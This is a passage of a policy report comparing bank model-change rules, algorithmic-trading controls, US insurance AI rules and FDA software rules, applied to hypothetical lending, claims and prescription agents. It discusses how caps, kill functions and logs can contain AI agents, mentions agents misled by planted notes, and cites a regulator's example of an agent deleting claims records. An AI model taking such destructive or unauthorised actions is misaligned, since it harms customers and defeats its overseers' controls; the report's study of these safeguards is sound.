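Models that update themselves face stricter conditions. The bank has to justify using one, monitor how each update affects the output, and detect when a series of small automatic changes has become a material one. It also needs a process that stops the model from automatically making any change that requires permission or prior notice. This appears to leave very little room for automatic updates, because prior notice is required for changes to the weights of rating criteria and for changes to the estimation data that go beyond adding the latest observations once a year. With a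 two-month notice period, a model that refitted itself every night could have about 60 versions waiting to be used.

Some banks told the EBA that rules like these might deter them from developing machine-learning models. The EBA replied that credit risk is not supposed to change frequently, so a model's parameters should generally be stable. This is convincing for default risk, because it takes a year to find out whether a borrower defaults within a year, so one more day of data can add little. The argument wouldn't apply to a card-fraud model, because thieves change their methods quickly and the bank soon learns of the fraud.

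The ECB also expects banks to be able to reproduce their models, including by recording the random seeds used in training and, in some cases, the order of the training data. ASIFMA called a similar expectation in Singapore unrealistic for models that continuously update. A European bank can probably meet the ECB's expectation for a capital model it trained itself, but not for a language model it rents.

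### Why an agent has no capital figure

A threshold on the result is useful for supervising an agent because it works whatever caused the change. A bank that regularly recalculated such a figure for its hardship agent wouldn't need to know whether a vendor's update, an edited instruction or 400 new notes had moved it, but a suitable figure is hard to find.

An insurer could reasonably use total payouts to flag changes to its claims agent for review. The total wouldn't show whether a change was good, since an agent that pays 10% less may be catching more fraud or cheating honest customers. But a 7% fall in risk-weighted assets may also be good or bad, and the threshold only determines whether a supervisor looks at the change.

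The more serious problem is that errors that cancel out do little harm in a capital figure but can harm customers when an agent handles claims. If a model overstates one borrower's risk and understates another's by the same amount, the bank still holds about the right capital, because the same capital absorbs losses on both loans. But if an update made a claims agent pay 200 customers £500 more each and another 200 customers £500 less, the second group would have reason to complain even though total payouts hadn't changed.

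The hardship agent is even harder to measure. The bank would care about how many deferrals it grants, who gets them, what they cost, whether its replies are accurate, and whether it reveals one customer's details to another, and no single unit covers all of these. A fall in deferrals could be as worrying as a rise, whereas the capital rules need to address only falls in required capital. Comparing two versions is also less reliable than for a capital model, because an agent's answers vary from run to run, and a new tool may make no difference on old cases because none of them called for it.

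A change to an approved model can alter what an agent that uses it does, with little effect on the capital figure. Suppose the hardship agent's instructions allow a deferral only if the default-risk model returns less than 10%, and a refit moves many applicants from 11% to 9%. The bank's risk-weighted assets might fall by 3%, which crosses no threshold, while the number of customers who qualify for a deferral doubles. For material changes, the ECB expects banks to assess the effect on everything the model's estimates are used for. For smaller changes, it generally expects them to test for such effects on a sample of cases only if there is evidence of a possible effect, and the team that refits the model may not know that the agent exists.

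Two of the bank rules' other measures would suit agents better. The first is how many borrowers change grade, and a bank could similarly count the customers whose outcome changes. The second is a threshold the EBA proposes for extending a model to additional loans. A bank would need permission if the new loans' risk-weighted assets equalled 15% or more of those the model already covers. This measures how much more business the model handles, so nobody has to judge whether its answers are right. A bank could measure its agent's authority in the same way, and raising the limit from three deferred payments to six would count as a 100% increase. But this measure would not capture an edited instruction or a misleading note, because these change what the agent does within its existing authority.

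## Algorithmic trading rules: regulating what software does

Trading software was buying and selling shares without human approval long before banks had AI agents. Securities regulators in Europe and the United States supervise it mainly by limiting what it can do in the market, so they rarely need to decide whether a trading program is a model.

### What counts as algorithmic trading

MiFID II, the EU's main directive on securities markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only pass orders to an exchange, confirm them or process completed trades, because these systems don't set any parameters.

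The definition applies whatever method a program uses, so it covers a program that buys whenever a price falls by 2% as well as a neural network. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, says in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that trading is still algorithmic when a trader authorises every order, because the computer has set the terms. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided that no algorithm then executes the trade.

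The UK version of the supporting rules, Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, treats human intervention as limited when an automated system makes decisions "according to pre-determined parameters". That phrase fits language models poorly, and a firm could argue that a model which chooses its own steps has no such parameters. The argument would probably fail in the EU, because ESMA counts strategies driven by machine learning as algorithmic trading.

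Suppose a bank regulator copied the MiFID II approach and covered any software that sets the terms of a change to a customer's loan. The rule would cover the hardship agent, because it decides whether to defer payments, how many and from when. It would also cover the simple deferral script. Both would stay covered even if a loan officer had to approve each deferral. The rule would not cover the default-risk model if the model only gave a loan officer a 7% estimate, but it probably would once the agent used that estimate to set terms. This is nearly the reverse of the 2011 American definition, which easily covers the default-risk model but is hard to apply to the agent. A regulator could sensibly use both definitions.

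Firms would still have to decide what to count as one system. ESMA warns that, without a shared interpretation, trading firms may count their trading across many markets as a single strategy or claim thousands of strategies. A bank has much the same choice when it lists 40 agents that share a language model. ESMA wants each strategy to have a defined objective and trading behaviour that supervisors can distinguish from that of other strategies.

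### The controls, from testing to shutdown

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the detailed controls. Before a firm deploys a trading algorithm or makes a "substantial update" to it, the firm must test that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must run these tests away from its live systems, and someone designated by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the number of exchanges it trades on, and its orders and positions.

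Further checks apply to each order before it reaches the market. A price collar blocks an order outside a set price range. Other limits block unusually large orders and cap the number of messages the software can send. A throttle counts how often a strategy has run and, after a preset number of repeats, disables the system until a designated employee turns it back on.

ESMA uses the term "hard block" for a limit that traders can't override by themselves. It also recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader at lower thresholds. Trading software often splits a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders, each of which could pass a size limit even if the total would not. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the parent order and the running total as well as each child order.

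During trading, the trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor the algorithm, with alerts arriving within five seconds of a problem. The firm needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must also know which algorithm sent each order. Once a year, the risk team reviews the algorithms and controls and writes a validation report, which senior management must approve. The firm also tests whether its systems could handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

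ESMA interprets "substantial update" broadly, as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include retraining a machine-learning component, replacing an outside supplier, changing decision rules and moving into new markets. These correspond fairly closely to four of the five changes to an agent. For the fifth, a change in memory, the nearest provision is ESMA's warning, similar to the PRA's, that small recalibrations can add up, but neither regulator sets a threshold.

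The regulation's rules on communication may be more useful to a bank than the definition of an update. A trading firm must record what each material software change was, when it was made, and who made and approved it. It must also tell the risk and compliance teams about any change in what its systems do. Under such a rule, the bank would have to tell its validators about an edit to the hardship agent's instructions that made the agent more generous.

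### The American market access rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. The rule covers brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system. It applies whether a person or a program creates an order, so it does not need to define an algorithm.

The SEC was worried that some brokers let customers send orders under the broker's identity without any checks. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

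*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls designed to reject any order that would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or duplication of other orders. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, so a customer's assurance that it has its own is not enough. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

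A bank regulator could similarly cover everything that can write to a bank's loan system, including agents, scripts and employees. This scope is probably the easiest to determine, since the bank can look up which accounts have that access. By contrast, the OCC's framework ranks systems partly by the consequences of failure, which someone has to judge.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker involved in about 10% of trading in listed US shares, made millions of unintended trades in about 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million on them. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in its order router. The router split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once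 a parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When orders for the programme arrived on 1 August, the seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled.

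The faulty code processed 212 customer orders and produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its trades also moved prices, which changed what other investors paid or received.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to repair the router while it was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay $12 million. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

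A second technician might have spotted the missed server, but the lack of an automatic limit on the whole firm's exposure mattered more. The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to any system that could block an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that didn't show the limits or generate alerts. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

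The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. At that pace, an automatic cap of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If the loss had stayed in proportion to the positions, it would have been about $7 million.

A definition of a model would not have prevented this failure. Knight was a broker, so the bank guidance didn't apply to it. Even at a bank, the router would probably have fallen outside the 2011 definition because it produced orders rather than estimates. A validator who examined it anyway would have found that the new code worked, as it did on seven servers. Knight had intended to delete the faulty code, so a reviewer of the new version would have had little reason to look at it. The PRA's expectations for complex rule-based methods mention electronic trading systems and come closer to covering the router, but they would have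 helped only if they had led the bank to install the missing limit.

However, the market access rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance department had led an assessment that concluded the firm complied, but the assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms under the UK version of the European rules. It found better governance than in 2018 but material weaknesses in testing, compliance oversight and surveillance for market abuse, according to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*. Limits on actions therefore still depend on firms' diligence, but they are easy to verify, because an examiner can ask the firm to send an oversized order in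 a test system and see whether the limit blocks it.

### Regulators' statements on AI in trading

ESMA (2026) acknowledged in a February briefing that neither MiFID II nor the 2017 regulation specifically addresses AI. Some firms now use generative AI, deep learning or reinforcement learning to produce trading signals, and conventional algorithms then act on them, often without human intervention. ESMA wants firms to consider the risks of these signals when setting order limits, and wants supervisors to check how firms' annual self-assessments deal with AI.

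ESMA also concludes that trading algorithms should be explainable, because compliance staff have to understand them. This goes further than the regulation, which requires only that compliance staff have "at least a general understanding" of how the systems operate. A firm that uses a large neural network may be unable to explain a particular order, but it can still block orders that are too large.

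Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, was more doubtful about the existing rules in a June speech on agents in trading and payments. According to Seers (2026), she said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that keeping a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) also covers risks to the whole financial system. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes her suggestion of guardrails that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Each firm's own limits may not be enough if many firms' agents use the same language model and sell at the same time. Banks that rent the same model to handle hardship requests have a similar problem, because one vendor update could make all their agents stricter at once.

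### What carries over to the hardship agent

Most of the trading controls have a fairly natural equivalent for an agent that alters loans.

| Trading control | Equivalent for the hardship agent |
|---|---|
| Maximum order value | At most three deferred payments |
| Firm-wide capital threshold | A daily cap on the total amount deferred |
| Check on the parent order | A running total for each customer across all her cases |
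| Throttle on repeated execution | A stop after a set number of deferrals, until a named employee restarts the agent |
| Kill function | Cutting the agent's access to the loan system and sending requests to staff |
| Price collar | None, because a deferral has no market price |

The agent's existing limit applies to one decision at a time, so it wouldn't prevent a failure like Knight's. Suppose the agent normally handles 50 cases a day and monthly payments are £500. If it deferred three payments in every case, the total would be £75,000 a day, and the bank sets a daily cap of £100,000. A vendor's update then makes the agent defer three payments for anyone who asks, word spreads online, and 2,000 customers apply in one day. The agent would defer £3 million without the cap, but the cap stops it after 66 customers.

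The cap would also stop the agent if a large local employer closed and 200 customers genuinely needed relief on the same day, so the bank needs a quick way to make exceptions. Trading firms may temporarily allow a blocked order in exceptional circumstances if the risk team verifies it and a designated person authorises it. A bank could use the same procedure.

The bank should enforce the cap in the loan system rather than in the agent's instructions. An agent can misread an instruction or make an exception because of a misleading note, but the loan system can reject a fourth deferred payment. The system should also count payments deferred in earlier cases, or a customer could get six payments deferred by applying twice.

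A kill function is less powerful here than in trading, where it cancels orders that the market has not yet executed. The agent's deferrals take effect immediately. The bank could hold each deferral for a few hours before applying it, and have the agent tell customers that the decision is provisional. Staff could then cancel deferrals during that time, but customers would wait longer for a final decision.

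Like the capital thresholds, these limits work no matter why the agent is too generous. The exception is a new tool, which may let the agent act where the limits don't apply.

### Refusals, advice and slow drift

Limits on actions offer almost no protection against wrong refusals. An agent that refused every customer would never reach a cap on deferrals. The bank could set an alert for an approval rate below, say, 30%, but the agent could refuse the wrong people without changing the rate. Bad advice is just as hard to limit. If the agent gives a customer the wrong figure for the extra interest she will owe, the error will not show up in the number or value of payments deferred.

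The limits also miss slow changes. If the agent's notes lead it to grant one unjustified deferral a day, the daily total barely moves. Knight's failure showed up within minutes as a huge position, but a customer who was wrongly refused may never complain, and the bank may never find out.

A bank could catch some wrong refusals by letting the agent grant relief on its own but requiring a person to confirm every refusal. If the agent would refuse 20 of its 50 daily cases, staff would have to read those 20. Breeden's doubt is about involving people in every action an agent takes, and reviewing one kind of decision is much more manageable. Staff might still approve the refusals without much thought, and they wouldn't see cases where the agent granted one month of relief to someone who needed three.

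A cap on payouts by the insurer's claims agent has the same weakness, since it doesn't protect a customer who receives too little. The clinic can come closer to a price collar for its prescription-renewal agent by setting a maximum dose for each drug and blocking any renewal above it. But a maximum dose wouldn't help a patient whose prescription the agent wrongly refused to renew.

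## United States insurance: filed rating models and a broad definition of AI

Car insurers in the United States use software to set premiums and to handle claims. Federal law leaves insurance regulation to the states, which treat these two uses very differently. An insurer files the formula behind its premiums with the state and has to file again to change it. The software that handles claims is subject mostly to general expectations about governance. Many states took these from a 2023 text by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate. The NAIC can't make law, so its texts take effect only where a state adopts them.

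### Rates on file

State laws generally require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Car and home insurers demonstrate this by filing their rates, and in many states they also file the predictive model behind them. Some states must approve a filing before the insurer can use it, while others let the insurer use it right away and can object later. Either way, the insurer has to charge what the filing specifies.

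This applies to price cuts as well as increases. Recamara (2026) reports in *Connecticut regulator flags auto and home rate cuts from major insurers* that Connecticut found 38 filings that lowered premiums for some policyholders, including an average cut of 14% in Farmers' car rates. The European thresholds for capital models apply only to falls in required capital, but a rate can be wrong in either direction, since one that is too high harms customers and one that is too low may leave the insurer unable to pay claims.

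Many rating models are generalized linear models (GLMs). In the common multiplicative form, the insurer multiplies a base rate by a factor for each of the customer's characteristics, such as age and district.

The NAIC's guidance for reviewing these models is a 2020 white paper, *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*. It recommends that reviewers check where the data came from and how the insurer adjusted them, which variables the model uses, and whether each variable is related to expected losses. Reviewers should also check how the rating plan turns the model's output into factors and how much individual premiums will change, as well as how often the insurer updates its data and refits the model. A reviewer who knows all of a customer's characteristics should be able to calculate that customer's premium from the filing without consulting the insurer.

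A model that keeps learning would fail that last test. Suppose an insurer files a base rate of $800, a factor of 1.25 for drivers under 25 and a factor of 1.10 for a certain district. A young driver there who buys a policy in January pays 800 × 1.25 × 1.10 = $1,100. The insurer lets the model refit itself every month, and each refit raises the factor for young drivers by 0.01. By July the factor is 1.31, so an identical driver pays 800 × 1.31 × 1.10 = $1,152.80. That is $52.80 more than the filed rate, although nobody at the insurer decided to raise the price.

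The insurer can refit its model as often as it likes, but it has to file the new factors before using them to set premiums, even though they may well predict accidents better. This keeps the formula stable but makes it less accurate, since premiums will lag behind when repair costs rise quickly. The insurer could try to file the learning procedure instead of the factors, perhaps with a ceiling of 1.35 on the factor for young drivers. The regulator could then check the procedure, but still couldn't work out what any particular customer should pay.

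Changes in a customer's circumstances don't require a new filing. When a driver turns 25, the insurer applies a different factor that is already on file. The insurer can also update her driving score every month, as long as it converts the score into a premium using the method it filed.

The filing specifies how the insurer prices a given set of facts, but it contains much less about how the insurer's software establishes those facts. Suppose an AI quoting agent reads each application and decides whether the customer uses her car for business, for which the filed factor is 1.15. If the agent decides that she does, her premium rises from $1,100 to $1,265. A vendor's update to the agent's language model could move hundreds of customers into the business category without changing a number in the filing.

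### The model bulletin and its definitions

The NAIC adopted its *Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* on 4 December 2023. The Connecticut Insurance Department (2024) described its own version as guidelines for how insurers govern AI and advice on what examiners may ask to see. Insurers should have a written program for using AI responsibly, and their decisions must comply with existing insurance law whatever technology they use. Connecticut was the third state to adopt the bulletin, after Alaska and New Hampshire, according to an article on JD Supra. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted it, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

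The table applies three of the bulletin's definitions to the claims agent and its repair-cost model.

| Term | Definition | Does the claims agent fit? |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | A machine-based system that pursues given objectives and generates predictions, recommendations, content "or other output influencing decisions made in real or virtual environments" | Yes |
| Predictive model | "the mining of historic data using algorithms and/or machine learning" in order to find patterns and predict outcomes for use in decisions | The repair-cost model does; the whole agent fits only arguably |
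| Machine learning | A field concerned with "the ability of computers to learn from provided data without being explicitly programmed" | Machine learning produced two of its parts |

An insurer might argue that a payment is a decision and not an output that influences one, and a British bank could make the same argument about a deferral. The argument is weak for the insurer because the bulletin adds that AI systems have "varying levels of autonomy".

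The second definition is harder to apply. Paying a claim isn't predicting an outcome, so the agent as a whole seems to fall outside it. But the agent might have recorded, after many claims, that one garage's first estimates usually come down by 15%, and might use this note to decide what to pay. It would then have found a pattern in historic data and used it in a decision, which is roughly what the definition describes, although no statistical model was involved. The classification matters somewhat because the bulletin's more specific expectations, such as an inventory and checks for model drift, concern predictive models. Model drift is a decline in performance as new data come to differ from the training data.

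The third definition describes machine learning as a field of research, so no system can itself be "machine learning" under it. The agent's language model and its repair-cost model both came from that field. The agent's notes arguably count as learning too, since nobody programmed the 15% rule.

### Should the rules cover only autonomous systems?

In 2025 the NAIC began drafting the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questions for examiners that it has since renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2026). The tool uses the bulletin's definitions where they exist, so insurers who thought those definitions were too broad now had a reason to contest them.

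Regulators edited a draft at a public session in Florida in December 2025. The American Council of Life Insurers wanted it to exclude algorithms that don't make autonomous decisions, according to the minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). Amanda Theisen, an Iowa regulator, replied that such systems still influence decisions. Mary Block of Vermont agreed, and the regulators left the text unchanged.

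The ACLI's proposal would have kept the claims agent in scope and excluded a model that advises a human adjuster. The American bank guidance that followed in April 2026 did nearly the reverse. The ACLI was mainly concerned about the burden of reporting many familiar systems, not the novelty of agents.

In February the ACLI tried again, asking the regulators to delete the word "augment". In the tool, "augment" means suggesting an answer to a person who makes the decision. The working group's chair, Nathan Houdek of Wisconsin, kept the word. According to the NAIC minutes, he wanted broad language during the pilot and was open to narrowing it afterwards.

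The regulators were probably right not to limit the tool to autonomous decisions. If they had, an insurer could take its claims agent out of scope by having an adjuster click "approve" on every payment, even if the adjuster approved 300 a day without reading any of them. Whether a system counted as autonomous would then depend on how carefully people reviewed its decisions, which is one of the things examiners want to find out.

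### The dispute over externally-trained models

Property insurers had a different complaint, about the draft's definition of "externally trained models" as "transferred learnings from pre-trained models" that a third party developed on outside data. At the February meeting, David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) worried that this definition could include general-purpose generative AI. He suggested excluding foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. Houdek replied that the working group had already made most of the edits Snyder wanted and would consider his concerns.

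Snyder's objection is strongest for the tool's questions about data. They cover 24 types, from aerial imagery to criminal convictions, and the insurer is asked where it got each type used to train or test a model. The NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) summarises comments that foundation models lack a record of where their training data came from, which makes these questions hard to answer. If a language model was trained on much of the public internet, its training data probably included text about almost everything on the list. An insurer could truthfully report this, but an examiner would learn very little from it.

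However, excluding foundation models from the whole tool would leave out the part of the claims agent that the insurer understands least. A better compromise would be to exempt them only from the questions about training data. The dispute over the label matters less than it seemed to in February, because the September 2026 draft, version 5.0, kept the definition unchanged but doesn't use the term in any of its questions. Its questions about high-risk models instead cover who developed the model, whether the insurer bought it, and whether the insurer can modify it.

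### Fixed formulas and generalized linear models

A third dispute concerned simpler models. In February, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies asked to limit the definition of "predictive model" to models that use machine learning. In a July letter that the NAIC published with its September draft, the ACLI complained that "AI System" could cover fixed pricing formulas and rule-based methods that can't adapt. It argued that these methods are transparent and that regulators may already review them in rate filings. At a minimum, it wanted the tool's questions to exclude GLMs.

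The regulators did the opposite. In Version 5.0, they describe GLMs as a machine learning technique that can cause unfair discrimination, and ask insurers to count them separately from generative and agentic AI and from other models. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described this as broadening the pilot's scope. Separate counts at least let an examiner set the GLMs aside when they aren't relevant.

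The ACLI has a good argument about a GLM that sets car premiums, since a regulator may already have examined that model in detail. The argument doesn't work for a GLM that selects claims for fraud investigation, because an insurer wouldn't normally include it in a rate filing.

It remains unclear whether the tool covers simple scripts. A script that pays every windscreen claim below $300 is machine-based, has an objective and produces an output, so it seems to be an AI system. But version 5.0 also defines an AI model as something that learns from data and is an "integral component" of an AI system, and the script has no such component. The ACLI asked the NAIC to expressly exclude fixed rules, but the draft doesn't.

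### The twelve-state pilot

Twelve states, including California, Colorado, Connecticut and Florida, began testing the tool in March 2026 and planned to continue through September. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it to insurers as a separate questionnaire. States could change the questions or add their own.

InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reports that in December 2025 insurance trade groups complained in a joint letter that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, and that regulators could apparently penalise companies for what it revealed. Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a guide by lawyers, advises companies to treat a request as if it were an early examination.

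The insurers' answers are confidential, so the public results are mostly changes to the tool. After feedback from the pilot, the regulators added an explicit request for an inventory of models, guidance on how insurers should decide what is material, and questions about transparency and outside suppliers. They planned another round of comments in the autumn and aimed to adopt a final version at the NAIC's fall meeting.

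Version 5.0 also added a definition of agentic AI, which the bank regulators had excluded without defining. The definition covers AI systems that work towards a goal in several steps without needing a person's input at every one. The claims agent fits this well, but the fraud model that refits itself every night probably doesn't.

The draft is less clear about what insurers should count. It defines agentic AI as a kind of system but asks for the number of "Generative/Agentic AI Models". The claims agent is one system containing a language model and a repair-cost model. One insurer might report it as a single agentic model, while another with the same agent reports one generative model and one "other" model. An examiner comparing the two insurers would think they had different technology. The instructions say that some answers may fit a system better than a model, or the reverse, and tell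 companies to discuss such cases with their regulator.

### What the tool asks about changes and agents

An insurer must report how many AI systems it introduced during a period the regulator chooses. For each high-risk model, it gives the version number, implementation date and date of the last test, and explains how it tests for drift. Examiners are also interested in change histories, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*.

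Other questions suit agents better. Insurers explain how they assess a system's autonomy and whether its actions are reversible. For systems that directly affect consumers, they describe whether a person is involved, how they find and correct errors, and whether they cut staff when they introduced the system. The reversibility question is particularly good. At an August meeting, Nevada regulator Gennady Stolyarov contrasted a chatbot that gives a customer false information, which staff can correct, with an agent that permanently deletes the company's claims records to free up storage.

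But version 5.0 has no questions about changes to an agent's instructions, tools or notes. An insurer could accurately report that its claims agent runs version 4.2 of a language model, which it introduced in March and tested in June. By September the agent might have three more months of notes and twice the payment limit, and those answers would all still be correct.

The regulators had heard about this problem shortly before they published the draft. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, told the August meeting that a company may have to control the prompt, memory, tools and permissions as well as the model. He described tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which AI models attempted multistep cyberattacks. Raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by 59% without retraining. An insurer could make an agent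 more capable, and perhaps riskier, just by letting it work longer. Imsirovic concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment.

He suggested that insurers decide in advance which changes require a new validation, test an agent's permissions, log its actions and be able to return it to a safe version. Some controls depend on contracts with vendors, and he warned that the right to test a vendor's system or get notice of updates can be much harder to obtain. In March, another NAIC group discussed a proposed framework for regulating outside suppliers of data and models, according to Silverstein's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting*.

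Few insurers may have agents for which such questions matter. Imsirovic said that agentic AI is mostly in early pilots and that most of the uses he sees are low-stakes, such as answering common questions. But Fenwick's *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*, a law firm's overview, reports that industry publications had documented real use in claims, fraud detection and underwriting by mid-2025. Both accounts could be accurate if a few insurers are far ahead of the rest. The tools for riskier uses are also spreading quickly. Imsirovic cited a review of more than 177,000 agent tools, also by the AI Security Institute, in which the number of servers able to execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

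### The same customer, under two sets of rules

The table compares a filed pricing model with a claims agent in a state that has adopted the bulletin and uses version 5.0.

| Change | Filed pricing model | Claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | New filing before the insurer charges the new factors | Questions about drift, testing and version numbers |
| Vendor's update | New filing if it changes the filed method | Questions about how the insurer tests vendors' systems |
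| Edited instructions | New filing if a rating rule changes | No specific question |
| New tool or permission | New filing if it adds a rating variable | General questions about autonomy and reversibility |
| Memory built up in use | Can't alter the filed factors | No specific question |

Suppose the young driver who pays $1,100 damages her car. The repair-cost model estimates $4,000, but the claims agent finds its note about the garage, takes off 15% and pays $3,400. The insurer would have to file new rates before charging her an extra $52.80, but it needs no filing for the note that costs her $600, and it may not know the note exists.

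The driver has some protection. State laws against unfair claims settlement practices apply to the agent as they would to a human adjuster, and she can complain to the regulator. But these laws mostly help after somebody has noticed the harm, and she may never learn that the insurer's own model estimated $4,000.

Regulators have good reasons not to regulate claims the way they regulate premiums. An insurer can write down a premium formula in advance because everyone with the same characteristics should pay the same amount. Claims depend on the facts of each case, and insurers have never had to file their human adjusters' judgment with regulators. Block compared overseeing an agent to supervising "a nonhuman employee", and insurers already know how to train employees, set their spending limits and supervise them.

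The comparison understates how far an agent's mistake can spread. An adjuster who distrusts a garage underpays only the customers whose claims she handles, while a shared note can affect every customer who uses that garage. Requiring insurers to file each note would be absurd, but examiners could more reasonably ask what the agent would have paid on a sample of claims without its notes, and look into large differences.

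The public can also see much less of the claims agent. Snyder pointed out that many states offer little confidentiality for rate filings, so outsiders can often study how an insurer sets its prices. He wanted regulators to use the tool only under their examination powers, where answers usually stay confidential. In December the regulators removed product reviews and form filings from the tool's stated uses, largely because its questions suited examinations better. This is understandable, but it may leave the reviewer of a rate filing with no standard questions about the quoting agent that puts customers into the business category.

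### Colorado's regulation and Connecticut's proposal

Colorado has made governance of insurers' algorithms a legal duty. A 2021 statute prohibits insurers from unfairly discriminating through external consumer data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and social media activity, or through algorithms and predictive models that use such data. A binding regulation on governance has applied to life insurers since November 2023, and the state extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. Insurers must keep a version-controlled inventory of these data and models, explain material changes to it, monitor the models for drift and report to the state. In a state with only the bulletin, an examiner who finds no record of changes can criticise the insurer's governance, but in Colorado failing to keep that record can itself be a violation of the law.

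The regulation closes only part of the gap, because its scope depends on the data a system uses. It probably doesn't cover a claims agent that reads only the claim file and photographs of the damage. If the insurer adds a tool that searches claimants' social media for signs of fraud, the regulation probably does cover the agent, although its language model hasn't changed. The note about the garage doesn't use external consumer data, so it wouldn't bring the agent under the regulation, even though it cost the driver $600.

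The statute also describes an algorithm as a process that informs human decision-making. An insurer could argue that an agent that pays claims without human involvement informs no human decision and so falls outside the definition. A regulator would probably reject this argument as contrary to the statute's purpose, and could point to the separate term "predictive model". Still, the definition is again written for systems whose output a person uses.

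Connecticut may go further on claims. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported on 4 December that insurers there would need both ongoing testing and mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions. These mechanisms would help if the claims agent exceeded its payment limit or used an unapproved tool. They wouldn't stop the agent from paying the driver only $3,400, because that payment is within its authority. Ongoing testing could reveal the underpayment, provided the insurer tests the agent with its current notes and compares its payments with those of experienced adjusters.

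## United States medical devices: which software is regulated and which changes need clearance

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so the same code can be a device in one product and ordinary software in another. Once the FDA has cleared a device, the maker must decide before each change whether to apply for clearance again. Both rules matter for the clinic's prescription-renewal agent, which checks for drug interactions and renews certain prescriptions without asking a doctor. Utah has been testing a real system like this since January 2026.

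### What makes software a device

The federal definition of a device covers products that are intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease and don't work mainly through chemical action in the body. A product doesn't have to produce an estimate to meet this definition. The renewal agent is probably a device unless an exclusion applies, because it decides whether a patient keeps getting a medicine, which is part of treatment.

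Congress excluded several kinds of medical software from the definition of a medical device in December 2016, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. One exclusion covers some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes the four criteria that this software must meet to be excluded.

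| Criterion | Drug-interaction program used by a doctor | Renewal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't analyse medical images or signals | Meets it | Meets it if it reads only written records |
| Displays or analyses medical information | Meets it | Meets it |
| Supports or advises a health professional | Meets it | Fails, because it acts without one |
| Lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice | Meets it if it shows its sources | Fails, because nobody reviews the decision |

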